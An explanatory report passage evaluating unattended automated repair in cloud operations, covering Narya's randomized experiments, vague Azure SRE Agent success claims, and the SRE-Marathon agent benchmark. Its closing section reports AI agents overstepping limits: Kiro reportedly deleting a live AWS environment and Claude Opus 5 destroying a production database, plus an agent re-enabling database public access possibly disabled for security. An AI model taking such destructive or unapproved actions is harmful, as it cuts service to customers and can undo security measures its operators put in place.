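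Narya instead assigns flagged machines to different actions at random and counts the interruptions that follow. The count starts when Narya assigns the action, even if the action starts hours later. Leaving out crashes during that delay would make slow actions look better than they are. The count also includes interruptions on the machines that receive the moved customers. If Narya flags a machine again during an experiment, the machine gets the same action again, so that the effects of two actions don't mix.

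The simplest version runs the experiment until one action is clearly best, then uses that action on every machine. A second version shifts gradually, choosing each action with a probability equal to its current chance of being the best. Suppose 20 machines had ten interruptions after action A, and 20 others had five after action B. Under Narya's statistical model, B has about a 90% chance of being better, so the next machine has about a 90% chance of getting B. As evidence builds up, fewer machines get the worse action.

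In March 2020, Narya's choices led to 26.2% fewer interruptions than the fixed sequence, counting only the hardware failures that Narya was designed for. Choosing the best action every time would have reduced interruptions by 35.4%, so Narya achieved about three-quarters of the possible gain. These figures are based on the number of interruptions per virtual machine, not on how long they lasted.

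Several of the experiments contradicted the engineers' expectations:

- **Disk controller errors.** About 85% of machines with this error failed within a week, so moving customers away seemed an obvious improvement on doing nothing. At first it made little difference, because many machines failed before the migration could finish. After several months, the action had cut interruptions by about 28%, mostly because it kept new customers off the failing machines.
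- **Soft reboots.** For the same error, Microsoft tried reloading the host's operating system while preserving the virtual machines. This had worked in a few offline tests. In service, Narya tried it on 51 machines and it failed on all of them, because they didn't meet its preconditions.
- **Cache errors.** Returning a machine to normal use after the waiting period, instead of forcing out the remaining customers, reduced interruptions by 25% during the experiment and by 50% once Microsoft adopted it everywhere. The old rule had been interrupting customers on machines that could have kept running.
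- **Slow disk responses.** Doing nothing looked slightly better at first. From late March 2020, moving customers away was consistently better. The engineers didn't know what had changed, but Narya switched to the better action.

Narya achieved this with a mediocre detector. About 79% of its warnings were right, and it predicted only 51% of the failures. Most of Narya's actions did little harm to a healthy machine, so in the rule for whether to act or ask, a small $H$ made up for a modest $q$ and Narya could still act without approval.

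Microsoft's engineers also limited the experiments by choosing the permitted actions for each kind of fault and capping the number of machines in each cluster that Narya could close to new customers. They guaranteed each action a minimum share of cases, typically 5% or 10%, so that Narya could detect when a previously worse action had become better. When Levy and colleagues simulated the disk-controller experiment without these safeguards, Narya settled on a single action too early in 27% of runs. In about a fifth of those runs, that action was the soft reboot, the worst option.

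These experiments are the strongest evidence that unattended correction can help customers, because they assigned actions to machines at random. But they compare automatic actions with each other and sometimes with doing nothing, never with an engineer's decision. They also need many similar failures, so an online shop whose payment database fails twice a year could not run one. Even in a cloud as large as Azure, half of the completed experiments took more than 29 days to reach a result.

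Microsoft has continued this work. In *Deoxys*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) use causal inference to recommend actions for unhealthy machines. A successor to Narya has been in service since 2024. In *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues credit it with reducing reboots by a further 36%, but they don't explain what they compared it with. If the successor can't move a virtual machine, it sends the customer a request to move it, often with a deadline.

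### What Microsoft counts as handled

The evidence for operations agents is weaker, although the numbers are larger. When Microsoft released its Azure SRE Agent in March 2026, it announced that its own teams had deployed more than 1,300 agents, which had "mitigated" over 35,000 incidents. A month later, *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (AbdulAziz, 2026) reported the same number of incidents as "handled autonomously" in nine months.

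The two descriptions differ in meaning, and neither announcement defines its term. An agent that correctly closes a false alert has handled it without mitigating anything, while one that restarts a server after an engineer approves has mitigated an incident but hasn't acted autonomously. AbdulAziz also writes that everything the agent does is subject to "human approval checks". In a 2026 demonstration, Microsoft described two repairs as needing minimal human intervention, "just approval clicks".

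One of those repairs also shows why a cleared alert is weak evidence of success. A web application had lost its connection to a database because someone had disabled the database's public access. The agent restored public access, and the application reconnected. In a real company, an administrator might have disabled that access to keep intruders out.

The figures for time saved are no clearer. *Reimagining AI Ops with Azure SRE Agent* (vyomnagrani, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the agent had saved more than 20,000 engineering hours. The March announcement gave the same figure. In April the figure was over 50,000 hours, although the number of incidents was still 35,000. That works out to about 34 minutes saved per incident in March and 86 minutes in April.

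AbdulAziz claims that one team, Azure App Service, cut its time to mitigation from an average of 40.5 hours with people alone to 3 minutes. The comparison is fair only if both figures cover the same kinds of incident. Suppose 90% of a team's incidents take an engineer 10 minutes each, and the other 10% take about 400 hours each, for an average of 40.5 hours. If an agent takes over only the easy ones and resolves each in 3 minutes, the team can truthfully report both numbers, even though its overall average would fall only to about 40.4 hours.

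According to Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026), the agent was working on more than 3,000 of the company's services by August 2026 and had processed over 1.5 million incidents, resolving "up to 50%" of them without human intervention. The 50% could be the rate for the best single service, so the total resolved this way might be anywhere from a small fraction of the incidents to about 750,000. Microsoft has not published how often an alert returned after the agent had resolved the incident, how often the agent made matters worse, or how similar services without the agent performed over the same period.

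Papers on such agents can use these terms just as loosely. *SuperDRI* (Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues) describes a Microsoft agent that investigates database failures and "reaches mitigation" in more than 90% of 61 test incidents. Its main tool can only read data, so the phrase apparently means that the agent found a suitable remedy, whether or not anyone applied it.

Microsoft doesn't let its agents act everywhere. According to its *azure sre agent*, a collection of posts that includes its announcements of November 2026, a new version for individual applications needs approval before it reads anything, and can propose corrections but not make them.

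### Over 90% of which incidents?

Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, makes stronger claims for a system that repairs the network of a major cloud provider. One agent classifies the incident, a second plans the repair, a third carries it out, and a fourth checks the result and reverses the repair if it failed. Before each action, software checks whether the network has enough spare equipment to run without the device being repaired.

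Malik reports that the system resolves more than 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without human intervention, in minutes instead of hours. It acts needlessly in under 5% of cases, and no needless action has affected customers. If these figures are right, the system is about as accurate as the protective relays on North America's power grid. But Malik gives percentages without the number of incidents or actions behind them, while NERC publishes how many times those relays operated and how many operations were wrong.

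The missing counts of actions matter most for the claim that no customer was harmed. After 300 actions without harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence, so 1,000 repairs a day could mean ten harmful ones. After 300,000 actions without harm, the upper limit at the same confidence is about 1 in 100,000, which a cloud provider could accept for many repairs.

The share of all incidents that fall into the well-understood categories is also missing. If it is 20%, the system resolves about 18% of all incidents on its own.

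The way the system grants autonomy also raises the published success rate. Agents may act alone only in categories where they have done well for some time, and they lose that permission if they begin to fail. This is a sensible precaution, but it removes the failures from the published rate. Suppose an agent resolves 95% of incidents in six categories and 40% in four others of the same size. Its overall success rate is 73%. If the company withdraws permission in the four weak categories, the success rate for autonomous repairs rises to 95%, although the agent is no better than before.

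### Sixty faults in an hour

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three demonstration applications, then repeated the same faults with nobody responding, a comparison that companies leave out. Most earlier tests, including SREGym, gave the agent one problem at a time. In SRE-Marathon, about 60 faults arrived within an hour, at an increasing rate. About six were active at once on average, and 10 or 11 at the peak. Some came from changes to code or settings that had passed the usual checks.

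Every two minutes, the test software started the agent, gave it all the alerts so far and allowed it 110 seconds to work. Each fault disappeared by itself after 4 to 12 minutes. A repair counted only if the agent made it before then and the symptoms did not return.

Tian and colleagues measured the harm to users as

$$D=\int \min\{1,\ e(t)+\ell(t)\}\,q(t)\,dt,$$

where $q(t)$ is the number of requests per second, $e(t)$ is the share that fail and $\ell(t)$ is the share that take longer than 2.5 seconds. For example, if a shop gets 10 requests a second and 20% of them fail for five minutes, $D$ is 600 requests. Dividing by the value of $D$ when nobody acts gives the *degradation level*. Above 100%, users had a worse time than if the agent had been switched off.

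The study tested ten methods. One was a fixed runbook that matched each kind of alert to a restart, a rollback or an extra copy of the service. The other nine used a language model, either Kimi K2.5 or GPT-5.6 Luna. The table gives averages over the three applications. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for Kimi and the second is for GPT.

| Method | Faults repaired in time | Degradation level |
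|---|---|---|
| Fixed runbook | 2.4% | 111% |
| Keep-agent | 1.7%, 1.7% | 92%, 85% |
| COCA | 2.3%, 1.1% | 132%, 88% |
| Codex | 1.1%, 2.3% | 132%, 86% |
| ReAct | 0.6%, 0% | 87%, 101% |
| Claude Code | 0%, 0% | 103%, 81% |
| OpsMem | 0%, 0% | 124%, 77% |
| OpenSRE | 0%, 0% | 100%, 93% |
| RAG | 0%, 0% | 151%, 94% |
| ORBIT | 0%, 0% | 93%, 99% |

No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults, though several could locate them. Keep-agent, which groups alerts by fixed rules and then asks a model for a plan, located 49% of the faults when the model was Kimi.

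Much of the difference between the agents' degradation levels may be due to chance, so the levels may not show that some agents helped users and others harmed them. ORBIT changed nothing in any run, yet its levels were 93% and 99%. OpsMem with Kimi made only five changes in three runs, and its level was 124%. Keep-agent and RAG with Kimi made almost the same number of changes, 69 and 68, and in both cases a little under half were aimed at services with no active fault, but their levels were 92% and 151%. Tian and colleagues compared each run with a single recording in which nobody acted. Several such recordings would have shown how much the level varies when nobody acts.

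The low repair rates are more reliable, because the test software checked each fault separately. Lack of time explains only part of the low rates. With GPT, Keep-agent's successful repairs took a median of about seven and a half minutes. If the faults' lifetimes were spread evenly between 4 and 12 minutes, about 55% of faults lasted longer than that.

The larger problem was the choice of remedy. ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, made 46 changes when run with Kimi, 44 of them to services whose faults it never repaired. The runbook made 179 changes, and only four were to a service whose fault was later repaired.

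One fault gave a service the name of a program version that could not be installed. The correct remedy was a rollback, because a restart or an extra copy would have used the same wrong name. In one run, Keep-agent rolled the service back within three minutes, and the service recovered. In another, Claude Code identified the right service but first tried two changes to its settings and a patch that the safety rules rejected. By the time it tried a rollback, the fault had only two minutes left, too little time for the rollback to take effect.

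Tian and colleagues made the test hard on purpose. They kept the cost below $8 a run, or about 18 cents each time the software started the agent. They chose cheap models because real systems produce many alerts, and newer models have since replaced both. A better model would probably choose the right remedy more often.

The load was also far heavier than in ordinary service. ReAct with Kimi repaired 50% of faults in short runs with five faults and 18% in short runs with ten, compared with 0.6% in the full test. However, faults in the short runs lasted until the end of the run, which gave the agent more time, and other conditions differed too. Results also varied with the sequence of faults, with ReAct repairing between 1.7% and 5.1% of them on one application.

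No engineer attempted the same faults, so it's unclear from the test whether a person would have done better. But the test shows that success with single faults poorly predicts how an agent will perform in a large outage. An operator could withdraw the agent's permission to act when more than two or three faults seem to be active, while letting it continue to investigate.

### When the correction causes the outage

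In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption to an AWS service in December 2025. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers had let the agent make changes, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in.

Amazon disputed this account of the cause and blamed user error, saying the engineer had broader permissions than intended. It argued that any developer tool or a manual change could have caused the same problem. It also said the interruption affected only one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one region in mainland China. Amazon then required a second engineer to review access to production systems.

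In both accounts, the agent was able to delete a live environment, which is what matters most for unattended action. Whether the error was the agent's decision to delete it or the engineer's handling of permissions, a rule outside the agent could have blocked the deletion or held it for approval. Deleting and recreating an environment can be a reasonable way to correct a faulty test system, but in production, customers lose the service until the new environment is ready.

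The same weakness was present later when Claude Opus 5 misidentified a live database as a test one and destroyed it. Separate credentials for test and production systems would have stopped the command despite this error.

Neither case shows how often agents cause outages, because nobody has published the number of comparable changes that agents made without trouble. The press is also more likely to report an outage that customers notice than a needless restart at night. To estimate the rate, a company would have to record every change an agent makes, including the harmless and useless ones, and check each for later damage. Owners of power-grid protection equipment already do this when it operates.
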